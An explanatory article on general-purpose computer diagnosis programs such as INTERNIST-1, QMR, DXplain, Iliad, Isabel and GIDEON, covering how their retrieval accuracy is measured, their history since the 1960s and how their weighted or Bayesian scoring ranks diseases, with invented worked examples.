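# General-purpose computer diagnosis systems: their accuracy, their specificity and why clinicians seldom use them

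## What do general diagnostic systems do, and how is their accuracy measured?

A general diagnostic system is a computer program that takes the findings a clinician enters about a patient (symptoms, signs, test results and medical history) and lists diseases that could explain them. Doctors call such a list a differential diagnosis. Researchers also call these programs DDX generators, DDSS or CDDSS. Such programs date back to the 1960s, and the best known are INTERNIST-1 and its successor QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Isabel. In tests, the right disease is often somewhere on the list, but few clinicians use the programs regularly.

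In an invented example, a 34-year-old man comes to a clinic ten days after a trip to northern Thailand. The clinician enters his age, his sex, the country and four findings: fever, severe headache, muscle pain and a low platelet count. The program compares these with a knowledge base of diseases, findings and the links between them, then lists ten possible diseases. Dengue is first and malaria second. Leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from water contaminated with animal urine, is sixth. The list also includes fibromyalgia, a long-term pain condition. The program orders no tests and makes no decision. The clinician discards most of the list and might ask the man whether he went swimming, since that could have exposed him to leptospirosis.

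DXplain is a general diagnostic system that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. Its knowledge base contains more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025, *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*).

### Which programs count as general

Most approved diagnostic systems handle one well-defined situation, such as telling melanoma from harmless moles or spotting early deterioration in patients recovering from an anaesthetic, according to *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues, 2022). Software that reads a scan or a photograph of the skin answers a question that somebody has already posed. A scoring rule for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, uses a handful of findings, but the clinician has to suspect the clot before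 using the rule. A general system is meant for the earlier stage, when the clinician does not yet know which disease to ask about.

Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016) used roughly the same definition in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, the main systematic review of the field. To qualify, a program had to help health professionals by producing a differential diagnosis from at least two items of patient data. They excluded tools for a single disease or speciality. GIDEON is hard to classify because it covers the whole field of infectious diseases but nothing else. It would work well for the traveller from Thailand, but not if he actually had leukaemia. It is not among the eleven programs in the review.

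Symptom checkers differ from other diagnostic systems in who uses them. Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, studied a tool that patients used to find suitable care. They call it a "diagnostic decision support system", a term researchers also use for DXplain and Isabel. The label is therefore a less reliable way to tell these systems apart than who enters the findings and what that person does with the answer.

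Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, mention an umbrella review (a review of reviews) in which decision support improved diagnosis by 9.9%. Most of the systems behind that figure dealt with single diseases, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a program performs when it has to consider all of medicine.

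### The problem they are meant to solve

General diagnostic systems are usually built to reduce diagnostic error, meaning a diagnosis that is wrong, late or missing. A reasonable current estimate is that it affects between 5 and 15% of patients. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives that range for people who seek medical care. The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* also gives an upper figure of 15%, but as a share of diagnoses rather than patients.

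Individual studies vary more widely, partly because they count different patients. In English general practice, *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* reports a possible, likely or certain missed opportunity in 4.3% of 2,057 consultations. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, found at least one error in 52 of 347 patients on Swiss medical wards (15%; 95% confidence interval 11.6 to 19.1%). A study in American teaching hospitals arrived at 23%, but it sampled only patients who died or went to intensive care. That figure drew much attention, including in Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024), though one of the researchers said in a release from Brigham and Women's Hospital that the study does not give the overall frequency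 of error in hospital.

The figures for American emergency patients are even less reliable. A report for a federal health agency suggested that more than 7.4 million of these patients may be misdiagnosed. According to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, the report extrapolated its overall estimates from four small studies, all from outside the United States.

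Reviewers struggle to agree on what an error is, even when they are assessing real patients. The two internists in the study by Marx and colleagues, working separately, gave the same verdict on 299 of the 347 records, but in 279 of those they agreed that there was no error. They both saw an error in just 18 patients. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43. After discussion with senior colleagues, another 32 disputed cases were counted as errors.

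Some researchers therefore count how often the diagnosis changed, which is easier. Marcin and colleagues compared the diagnosis that 1,204 Swiss patients received in the emergency department with the one on record two weeks later, and found a real discrepancy in 8.4%. They warn that a discrepancy is not necessarily a mistake, since some diseases become apparent only with time.

A list of possible diseases could help prevent some diagnostic errors. In 40 of the 52 patients with an error studied by Marx and colleagues, doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis or had considered it late. One patient arrived with fever, a fast pulse and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The team diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and when the patient got worse overnight they suspected a clot in the lung. The patient actually had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue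 and needs urgent surgery. A program given the findings at admission might well have listed that disease. But each error had an average of 6.7 contributing factors. In 31 of the patients, doctors had ordered a necessary test late or not at all, and a differential diagnosis doesn't fix that unless somebody acts on it.

### Four measures on one list

Suppose a blood test later shows that the traveller has leptospirosis. Suppose also that a panel of experts, before seeing the program's output, listed five diseases they would consider: dengue, malaria, typhoid fever, leptospirosis and scrub typhus, a mite-borne infection. The panel then goes through the program's ten suggestions.

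| Place on the list | Program's suggestion | Reasonable, in the experts' view? | On the experts' own list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dengue | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Malaria | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Influenza | Yes | No |
| 4 | Typhoid fever | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Lupus | No | No |
| 6 | Leptospirosis (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Cirrhosis | No | No |
| 8 | Migraine | No | No |
| 9 | Fibromyalgia | No | No |
| 10 | Rheumatoid arthritis | No | No |

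A case counts as a success if the correct diagnosis is on the system's list. The share of cases that succeed is the **retrieval rate**, which most studies call accuracy.

**Rank** is the position of the correct diagnosis, here sixth. A clinician who reads only the top five would miss it.

**Relevance** is the share of the program's suggestions that the experts judge reasonable. Five of ten pass, so relevance is 50%.

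**Comprehensiveness**, conversely, is the share of the experts' list that the program also named. The program named four of their five diagnoses and missed scrub typhus, so its comprehensiveness was 80%.

Influenza shows why the last two measures can differ. The experts had not thought of it, so it adds nothing to comprehensiveness, but they accept it once they see it. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994), a model for much later work, ran 105 difficult cases through DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR and compared the output with lists from ten expert clinicians. Each program likewise suggested about two diseases per case that the experts found relevant but had not originally considered. The retrieval rate does not count these suggestions, though they may be the most useful thing a program meant to jog the memory can offer.

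The odd entries in the invented list are also realistic. Fritz and colleagues gave Isabel the case of a 21-year-old man with a liver cyst whose wall had scarred. Its first suggestion was a cyst of the bile duct, which the human experts had also raised. Further down, it listed multiple sclerosis, fibromyalgia and bleeding inside the skull.

The word "relevance" can be ambiguous in this literature. Riches and colleagues use it mainly for the rank of the correct diagnosis, but sometimes for the share of suggestions that experts accept.

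### Why this "accuracy" differs from a blood test's

A blood test for malaria checks for one disease and gives a positive or negative result. Its accuracy has two parts, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how often the test is positive in people who have malaria, and specificity is how often it is negative in people who do not, so false positives lower its specificity.

A general system returns a list of possible diagnoses, which can be any length. The retrieval rate is the share of cases in which the correct disease appears on the list, however many wrong ones appear with it. A program that printed all 2,680 diseases in DXplain's knowledge base for every patient would score 100% on cases whose disease was in the knowledge base, but it would be useless. Riches and colleagues therefore use the term "accurate diagnosis retrieval" instead of "accuracy". Their pooled rate of 70% across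 studies means that the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list, which was sometimes very long, in 70% of cases. Ordinary specificity does little to correct for this, because even a poor list leaves out nearly all of the thousands of wrong diseases and so scores well.

A system's measured accuracy depends heavily on the cut-off, the point at which researchers stop reading down its list of diagnoses. Feldman and colleagues tested DXplain on 36 hard cases, entering all findings and laboratory results. The correct diagnosis was in the top 25 in 72% of cases and in the top five in 39%.

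The definition of success can matter even more. *Assessing the Performance of a New Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Support Tool* used 91 written cases, most of which had three expected diagnoses. The tool placed all the expected diagnoses in its top five in 26% of cases and in its top 20 in 68%. If one expected diagnosis is enough, the same lists succeed in 92% and 99% of cases, respectively.

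There is no agreed standard for how far down a system's list the correct diagnosis can appear and still count as a success. Fritz and colleagues counted only the first ten of Isabel's 100 suggestions, and think this is one reason their results were lower than earlier ones. *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases* found that cut-offs for rare-disease programs ranged from the top one to the top 100, and concluded that comparing the results made no sense. Riches and colleagues proposed that studies that do not report the correct diagnosis's rank should count it only if it is in the top five.

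Using the 105 cases from the 1994 comparison, Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) found in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that a program's success on a case was unrelated to the number of diseases it suggested. Reading further down a given ranked list can only raise the retrieval rate, but a likely explanation is that vague findings produce long lists and are also hard to diagnose, so the two effects cancel out. Whether the knowledge base contained the disease did predict success. Berner and colleagues concluded that no single score describes a program adequately.

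All these measures also require a known correct diagnosis, and often there isn't one. Fritz and colleagues collected 124 cases from a German online forum for doctors and accepted a diagnosis as correct if most of the doctors in the discussion favoured it. Only 46 cases met even that standard.

### Three ways to run a study

The cheapest design uses vignettes, which are written cases. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, 76 people, from medical students to consultants, worked on a set of 24 simulated paediatric cases. They recorded their diagnoses and plans before and after consulting Isabel, and two consultant paediatricians supplied the model answers. Because many people can work on the same case, a vignette study can separate the effect of the program from the difficulty of the case and show whether students gain more than consultants. Its weakness is that somebody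 has already taken the history, examined the child and written down what matters, and the participants have no other patients waiting.

In a second design, researchers enter the records of past patients into the program. Reviews call these "real" cases, which can mislead, because the program usually played no part in the patients' care. Such studies are good for testing what a program can retrieve when the final diagnosis is well established. Feldman and colleagues used cases whose diagnoses rested on definitive tests, follow-up or autopsy. The result still depends on who picks out the findings. Three physicians read each case, and in the subset that Feldman and colleagues checked, half of the findings that any physician marked as relevant were marked by only one of the three. Fritz and colleagues point out a further problem with published case reports, which are written after the fact and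 so give only a limited picture of a patient's first visit.

In the third design, clinicians use the program while they treat real patients. A review by Riches and colleagues found such real-time use in only three of 36 studies. An early example is *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, which the review lists as including 104 children.

DDX-BRO is the largest trial of this kind to measure diagnostic quality as its main outcome. Hautz and colleagues ran it in four Swiss emergency departments, which alternated between periods with and without Isabel, and included 1,204 patients in the main analysis. They judged diagnostic quality by what happened to patients rather than by scoring Isabel's list of diagnoses. They counted patients who died, needed unscheduled care or received a different diagnosis within 14 days, and those who moved unexpectedly from a ward to intensive care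 within a day of arrival. At least one of these events happened to 18% of patients in each group.

An outcome that counts return visits, changed diagnoses and deaths depends on how the program is used as well as on what it suggests, including whether the doctor entered the right findings and believed the answer. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program needs to know this overall effect, and Hautz and colleagues observe that good results on vignettes do not seem to carry over into practice. However, such an outcome is a less precise measure of diagnostic error. When other physicians reviewed 100 of the trial's records in full, they found a missed chance to diagnose in 54% of the patients whom the score had flagged and in 4% of the rest, so they found no diagnostic lapse in nearly half of the flagged patients.

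## How have these systems developed since the 1960s?

Before the programs were written, Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, described a doctor's thinking in terms of symbolic logic, probability and value theory. The doctor uses logic to find which diseases, alone or together, fit the patient's findings, and probability to judge how likely each is. Value theory helps the doctor choose a treatment while the diagnosis is still uncertain, by weighing the harm of each possible mistake. They wanted to understand how doctors reason, but their description was also precise enough to program into a computer.

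### The first programs calculated probabilities

Homer Warner, who ran a heart laboratory in Salt Lake City, applied probability to diagnosis. In *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, Warner, Toronto and colleagues credit Ledley and Lusted with the idea that diagnosis is a problem of conditional probability, meaning how likely a disease is given the patient's findings. They calculated this with Bayes' theorem, which combines how common a disease is with how often each finding occurs in it. In *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1963), Toronto, Veasy and Warner say that nobody had used explicit probability theory in diagnosis before they did in 1961.

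Warner and his colleagues hoped to make diagnosis more accurate and teaching more scientific, and to spare doctors from memorising a growing mass of statistics. They chose congenital heart disease because a catheter or an operation could later show whether the computer had been right. Their table gave the frequency of 50 findings in 33 conditions, including a normal heart. They took the frequencies from published studies and from 1,035 patients at their own laboratory, and estimated those for rare defects from known physiology. In *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964) reported that the program was as accurate as an experienced specialist.

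This approach was hard to extend to the rest of medicine. The heart program needed 1,650 frequencies. A full table for internal medicine, with hundreds of diseases and thousands of findings, would need millions, most of which nobody had measured. The heart program also assumed that each patient had exactly one of the listed conditions, but patients on medical wards often have several diseases at once.

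Narrow programs avoided most of this. In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal built a program for acute abdominal pain. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates it to 1971 and includes it among the first decision support systems in clinical use. The program had to distinguish between only a few common causes, such as appendicitis, and emergency departments face that question every day, so doctors always knew when it was relevant. Rogers, Ryack and Mobller, at an American naval medical laboratory, listed 58 diagnostic programs that had been tested by the end of 1978.

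### INTERNIST-1 took on all of internal medicine

In the early 1970s some researchers turned away from probability. Szolovits and Pauker recall in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that critics rejected the older flowcharts and probabilistic methods, while the first "expert systems", programs built from specialists' knowledge, reached expert level on limited tasks. INTERNIST-1 belongs to this movement, although it was not restricted to a limited task.

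INTERNIST-1's medical knowledge began with Jack Myers, who had chaired the department of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh for 15 years. Miller (2010) writes in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that Myers had a photographic memory, spent 20 hours a week in the library and was known as the "Sherlock Holmes" of American diagnosis. Randolph Miller joined the project as a medical student in 1973 and later led much of it, so his history is an insider's account.

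Myers's partner was Harry Pople, a computer scientist trained at Carnegie Mellon. Pople had Myers think aloud while solving difficult cases, and tried to turn what he heard into a program that reasoned from the causes of disease. They gave this up after a year because the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and the search for a single explanation never settled on an answer if a patient had two diseases, or one finding that no disease explained. Myers then suggested a simpler approach, a profile of each disease that listed the findings known to occur in it.

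INTERNIST-1 combined published research with the judgement of Myers and other senior clinicians. Myers did not trust even his own memory as a source, and allowed a finding into a disease's profile only if two separate groups of researchers had seen it in their own patients. The figures for how often each finding occurs in a disease also came from the literature. Myers and the other clinicians mainly contributed their judgement of how strongly a finding points to that disease.

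This made the knowledge base durable but very laborious to build. A volunteer, often a student or junior doctor, read 50 to 250 articles for one profile, which usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. Miller puts the total by about 2010 at 50 person-years. He also estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1 to 3% a year, far more slowly than its treatment. That is a good reason to build a program for diagnosis rather than therapy, but someone still has to update the profiles every year.

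In *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the first version of their system on 19 difficult published cases and concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not explain its conclusions or reason about anatomy, and it could barely represent how symptoms changed over time. In appendicitis, pain typically starts around the navel and moves to the lower right abdomen within hours, and fever follows. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have the lower-right pain and fever for a long time before developing pain around the navel. In INTERNIST-1 the two histories looked identical except for a label marking the pain as acute or chronic.

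The project then split. Pople designed new methods, called INTERNIST-II and CADUCEUS, that could handle time, anatomy and severity. These methods needed a much richer knowledge base, and the medical literature seldom recorded how findings develop over time in a usable form. Myers remarked that he had already given the project a person-decade and did not have a person-century left. He and Miller kept the existing knowledge base and built a different program around it.

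### The argument against the "Greek oracle"

That program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), began as an electronic textbook. Every month Miller printed out the knowledge base for Myers, several hundred pages at a time. When personal computers arrived, he wrote a program that let Myers browse and sort it on a screen, and the program gradually gained diagnostic functions.

By then the team had changed its mind about what doctors needed. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers had adopted an overambitious model of diagnostic support, and that this was partly why few doctors had accepted the programs. In the "Greek oracle" model, the doctor enters all the data and waits for a diagnosis. INTERNIST-1 worked this way. A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, much of which the doctor spent translating the case into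 the program's vocabulary or watching it work. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run it.

Miller later explained the argument's main point, that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a hard case. They have usually examined the patient, formed some ideas and got stuck on something specific. A program that starts from nothing ignores most of what they know and takes over the part of the work they do best. Miller also thought diagnosis was more than matching a name to a set of findings, because the doctor has to draw out the patient's story as the illness develops. He concluded that the intelligent user was the most important component of the system.

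QMR therefore gave the doctor a set of tools to choose from, most of which took seconds or a few minutes:

- As a textbook, it could list the findings that best confirm a suspicion of lupus, or the diseases that most resemble gout.
- From a few findings, it could suggest diseases that might explain them. For a patient with fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, it produced 135 possibilities, with a bacterial infection of the heart lining at the top.
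- It could criticise the doctor's own diagnosis, by showing which of the patient's findings the disease explained, which expected findings were missing and what to check next.
- For a long case, it could still run a full consultation of the INTERNIST-1 kind.

The critique function changed the doctor's role most. The doctor proposed a diagnosis and used the program to look for flaws in it, which was more like consulting a colleague than an oracle. The new model did not by itself keep the output short, as the list of 135 diseases shows.

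QMR's later history suggests that the oracle model was only part of the problem. Fred Masarie, Miller's co-author, left the university in 1990 to found a company that sold the program. First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later, but the university kept the rights to the knowledge base and the software. Sales eventually faltered, and QMR is no longer on the market.

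Miller blames a lack of training. Before QMR went on sale, the team had taught it to doctors at meetings of the American College of Physicians. The doctors expected functions it didn't have and didn't realize it had others. Even very capable clinicians needed more than an hour's lecture. They had to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them, so the course ran over three half-days. Miller hypothesizes that First Databank's buyers never got this kind of training. This is plausible, but he doesn't compare trained and untrained customers, and needing three half-days to learn a tool is itself a drawback. Even trained doctors still had to enter findings in the program's terms.

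Miller defended the wider field in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1994). He accepted that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but called the statement misleading because many simple diagnostic systems and some complex ones were already everywhere. His defence applies more to narrow programs than to general-purpose ones.

### Other builders wanted to prompt or to teach

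RECONSIDER, built at the University of California, San Francisco, was meant to remind doctors of diseases they might otherwise overlook, rather than to supply the diagnosis. Turtle, Sherertz and colleagues, in *"Expertness" from Structured Text* (1983), call it a "diagnostic prompting" program and think it is most useful early on, before extensive tests, when the doctor still has an open mind.

Turtle and colleagues also wanted a knowledge base that any physician could read and correct, unlike a matrix of probabilities. They therefore used an existing reference work that described 3,262 diseases in a terse, regular style, and wrote a program that matched the patient's findings against its words. The two computer scientists on the team were sure this would fail, since words without grammar are ambiguous. The physician who worked with them saw some early word counts and predicted that it would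 succeed. With so many diseases to search, the team thought users would tolerate some that did not belong on the list in return for fewer omissions. Later systems in this field have also listed diseases that did not belong.

Meditel's development is harder to trace. Riches and colleagues reviewed a 1975 test of Meditel on children in hospital and tests in general medicine from 1988 and 1990. It was on sale by the time of the 1994 comparison of four programs.

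Warner developed Iliad three decades after his heart program. He had moved his laboratories to the University of Utah in 1980, according to University of Utah Health's *Homer Warner Obituary*, and Iliad began when the chairman of medicine there asked for a computer-based learning tool for third-year students. *The Iliad Program* (Warner, 1992) reports that it had been part of the students' hospital training since July 1989 and that 30 other medical schools used it. Iliad returned to Bayes' theorem, but also grouped related findings into clusters so that the same evidence would not count twice. Building its knowledge of 650 diseases took more than 7,500 one-hour sessions with experts.

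Iliad was well suited to teaching. Because its knowledge base recorded how often each finding occurs in a disease, it could generate any number of simulated patients, and students who had practised on a disease got better at diagnosing it. Applied Informatics also sold Iliad to practising doctors, with less success. When eight physicians in southern Utah tried it for a few weeks, they found it interesting, but most thought entering the data took too long for a busy practice. Warner responded with simpler screens and a version in which patients could answer the history questions themselves. He also added a mode that started from the doctor's own diagnosis, much as QMR's critique function did.

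Octo Barnett's Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital began DXplain in 1984 and released it in 1986. It was both a reference work and a diagnostic aid. Its name reflects the aim of explaining why each disease was on the list, which INTERNIST-1 could not do. Edward Hoffer, who has worked on DXplain since its early years, says in Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* that such systems recall what physicians "may forget in the heat of the moment". Doctors first reached DXplain over a nationwide computer network, so they did not need a research account, as they had for INTERNIST-1, and the hospital could update one central copy.

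### GIDEON and Isabel

GIDEON (Global Infectious Diseases and Epidemiology Online Network), which dates from the 1990s, is deliberately narrower. Stephen Berger, a specialist in infectious diseases, designed its diagnostic part to combine the patient's findings with where and when infections occur. For the traveller from Thailand, the country would change the ranking of diagnoses as much as the fever would. GIDEON's other aim was to gather outbreak reports from around the world in one place.

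Isabel began outside academia, after doctors in England missed two dangerous complications of chickenpox, toxic shock syndrome and necrotising fasciitis, in three-year-old Isabel Maude in 1999. She survived after intensive care. Her father, Jason Maude, who worked in finance, then joined Joseph Britto, one of the doctors who had treated her, to build a web-based program that would remind clinicians of diseases they had not considered. RECONSIDER had the same aim. Isabel at first covered only children, and the early studies tested it on paediatric cases. Its builders later extended it to adults.

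### Which systems survive, and why others disappeared

Riches and colleagues found 11 tools in 2016 and knew that six were no longer commercially available. The six appear to be INTERNIST-1, QMR, Iliad, Meditel, RECONSIDER and ML-DDSS, a Spanish system, judging by how they describe the programs and which ones they leave out of their calculations for products on sale. INTERNIST-1 was always a research tool, and QMR replaced it, so the six were not all commercial failures.

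Lack of money partly explains why these systems disappeared. Miller points out that research agencies pay for new ideas but stop once a project needs only maintenance. The developers of a mature system then have to get support from their home institution, release it as open-source software for a small fee or turn to a commercial vendor. QMR and Iliad went to vendors, and each had to earn enough from doctors to keep a large knowledge base up to date. Slow data entry and poor training would have made that harder, though neither Miller nor Warner shows that they ended either product. It is unclear why Meditel and RECONSIDER ended.

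Massachusetts General Hospital, now part of the Mass General Brigham health system, still owns and develops DXplain and offers it over the internet to hospitals, medical schools and other health organisations. Students have been an important group of users. By 2005, more than 33,000 people had used it at least once, but this total is weak evidence of regular use at the bedside.

GIDEON belongs to a private company, GIDEON Informatics, which sells subscriptions to individuals and institutions. As of 2026, it is an online platform with five modules, only one of which produces a differential diagnosis. The others cover reference data, laboratory identification of microbes, maps and graphs of outbreaks, and analysis. A library or public health agency may therefore have good reason to subscribe even if its staff never enter a patient's findings.

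Isabel Healthcare, the company that grew out of Maude and Britto's project, depends more directly on diagnosis. It sells hospitals and individual clinicians web subscriptions to Isabel, which can be connected to an electronic health record. The company has a separate symptom checker for patients and has added ChatGPT to the professional version.

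## How does each system turn findings into a list?

DXplain, GIDEON and Isabel each rank diseases differently. DXplain weighs each finding for or against a disease, a method that goes back to INTERNIST-1. GIDEON multiplies probabilities, as Iliad did. Isabel compares the clinician's words with written descriptions of diseases.

### Weighted scoring in INTERNIST-1 and QMR

In an INTERNIST-1 disease profile, each finding has two numbers. **Evoking strength**, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding points to the disease. A 0 means the finding is too common to help, and a 5 means it essentially proves the diagnosis. **Frequency**, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding, from rarely to almost always. A third number, **import**, is how important it is to explain the finding, and it is the same for every disease. Myers's *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* gives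 a massively enlarged spleen an import of 5 and loss of appetite an import of 1.

The program turns these ratings into points, on scales that Miller and colleagues published in full:

| Rating | Patient has the finding, and it is in the profile (evoking strength) | Patient lacks a finding that is in the profile (frequency) | Patient has a finding that is not in the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
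| 0 | +1 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Their paper also prints the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, so an invented patient can be scored by hand. The patient has been drinking recently (+10) and has a tender right upper abdomen (+10), jaundice (+4) and a fever (+1), which makes 25 points. But the patient is eating normally, and most people with alcoholic hepatitis lose their appetite, so the disease loses 15 points and is left with 10. Loss of appetite would have added only one point, because so many other illnesses also cause it. If the patient also had a massively enlarged spleen, which is not in the profile, alcoholic hepatitis would lose another 40 points and fall to −30.

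To turn a ranking by score into a differential diagnosis, INTERNIST-1 separates diseases that compete to explain the same findings from diseases the patient could have at the same time. Two diseases are rivals if together they explain no more than one of them explains alone. Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine and a swollen big toe. Hepatitis and a blocked bile duct each explain the jaundice and dark urine, so they are rivals. Gout explains the toe, so hepatitis and gout together explain more than either does alone, and the program treats them as separate problems.

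Within a group of rivals, the program settles on the leading disease once it is at least 90 points ahead of the next. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that proves a diagnosis. The leader's absolute score doesn't matter. If the lead is too small, the program puts questions to the clinician, and the gap determines which ones:

- With a lead of 46 to 89 points, it asks about findings that point strongly to the leader.
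- With two to four diseases within 45 points of the top, it asks about findings that would separate them.
- With five or more that close, it asks about findings that are very common in those diseases, since each "no" may eliminate one.

After the program settles on a disease, it removes the findings that the disease explains and starts again with the rest. Diseases with a known link to the first one get a bonus of 20 to 100 points, depending on how often the two occur together.

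Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a published case of a woman over 55. The user entered 50 findings she had and 15 she did not. INTERNIST-1 ranked chronic active hepatitis first, with primary biliary cirrhosis, another liver disease, as the only close alternative. It set aside findings that hepatitis did not explain, such as sharp chest pain and an enlarged thyroid, and prompted the user for information about the fats in her blood to help distinguish the two liver diseases.

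### Where the scores go wrong

The same patient had a raised blood level of conjugated bilirubin (a yellow waste product that the liver processes) and bilirubin in her urine. The first usually leads to the second, so they are close to one piece of evidence, but INTERNIST-1 awards points for both. Miller and colleagues say that this double counting favours the most common explanation for a set of findings. They proposed adding an intermediate state, "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", that would earn the points once, which would have meant rebuilding the profiles around causes.

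INTERNIST-1 works through one problem at a time, which lets it diagnose several diseases in a patient. This approach also caused its most frequent error in the 1982 test, attributing a finding to the wrong disease, which happened six times. One patient had low potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so it was in that disease's profile, and the program treated it as explained when it should have looked for what had lowered the potassium. The profiles listed a disease's causes together with its effects, and the program could not reverse a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it.

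Myers also found that diseases affecting many organs tended to outrank diseases of a single organ, simply because their profiles listed more findings. The team therefore split these profiles by organ. Lupus of the kidney, for example, got its own profile, which competed with other kidney diseases and was linked to lupus as a whole.

The ratings were judgements. Exact frequencies seldom exist in the medical literature, so a frequency of 3 was the team's estimate, based on the evidence, that roughly half of patients have the finding. Evoking strength is harder to interpret because it mixes how specific a finding is with how common the disease is. An evoking strength of 3 means the disease is the most common cause of the finding, which may be true in Pittsburgh but not in Bangkok. A hospital with very different patients would in principle need different ratings throughout. Heckerman and Miller,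 in *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, considered two ways to read evoking strengths as probabilities, one based on their definition and the other on how the scoring used them, and designed an experiment to test both.

QMR kept the three kinds of rating. It could also group a patient's findings and propose a separate disease for each group, as *Testing the Decision Support Tool for Responsible Pain Management* describes.

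### DXplain's variant

DXplain's disease profiles are structured similarly to INTERNIST-1's. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease*, each pairing of a disease with a finding has two numbers, one for how often the finding occurs in the disease and one for how strongly it suggests the disease. Each finding also has a rating for how important it is to explain. These three values correspond to INTERNIST-1's frequency, evoking strength and import.

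DXplain also rates each disease by its prevalence, on four levels from very common to very rare, and by its importance, meaning the harm that could result if nobody considered it. The hospital calls the resulting calculation "a modified form of Bayesian logic", though four levels of prevalence are a crude substitute for actual probabilities.

The prevalence rating can make DXplain miss rare diseases. Feldman and colleagues found that in several of the nine cases DXplain missed in their test, the patient had a rare disease and mostly vague findings, such as fever, chills and anaemia. Many diseases fit such findings weakly, and DXplain then puts the common ones first. This order is sensible for estimating what the patient has, but less helpful for reminding doctors of diseases they have forgotten, because those are often the unusual ones. That was one of Myers's reasons for starting INTERNIST-1.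 Some versions of DXplain's screen reduce the problem by showing the top rare diseases separately.

### Bayes' rule in Iliad and GIDEON

A program that uses Bayes' rule keeps the two things that evoking strength mixes together apart. It starts with the **prior probability** of each disease, which is how likely the disease is before anyone looks at the findings. It then multiplies this by the frequency of each of the patient's findings in that disease. For a disease D and findings F₁ to Fₙ:

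P(D | F₁, …, Fₙ) = P(D) × P(F₁ | D) × … × P(Fₙ | D) ÷ S

The vertical bar means "given", so P(F₁ | D) is the share of patients with disease D who have the first finding. S is the sum of the same products for all the diseases being considered, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 100%. The formula assumes that the patient has exactly one of these diseases and that the findings are independent given the disease. Among people with dengue, for example, those with a rash must be just as likely to have a headache as those without one.

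In an invented example, a traveller with a fever has dengue, malaria or typhoid. Dengue is the most common of the three in country A, and malaria in country B. The traveller then develops a rash.

| | Prior share | Share of patients with a rash | Product | Probability after a rash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | | | | |
| Dengue | 60% | 50% | 30.0% | 92% |
| Malaria | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 2% |
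| Typhoid | 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 6% |
| **Country B** | | | | |
| Dengue | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 35% |
| Malaria | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | 23% |
| Typhoid | 15% | 20% | 3.0% | 42% |

The rash favours dengue over malaria by the same factor of 25 in both countries. In country A, it makes dengue nearly certain. In country B, dengue's prior is so low that typhoid becomes the most likely diagnosis, and all three diseases remain quite possible. Only the priors differ, so a program with the frequencies for one country can be used in another once somebody supplies the local priors.

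GIDEON uses two spreadsheets, one with the frequency of every symptom in every disease and the other with the incidence of every disease in every country (Berger, 2005). For each infectious disease that fits the patient, the program multiplies the symptom frequency by the incidence and compares the results. In Berger's example, a patient has fever and joint pain after a trip to Indonesia, and GIDEON ranks chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral infection, first. With the same findings, a setting that replaces the country with a bioterrorist attack puts Ebola first, at 42.9%.

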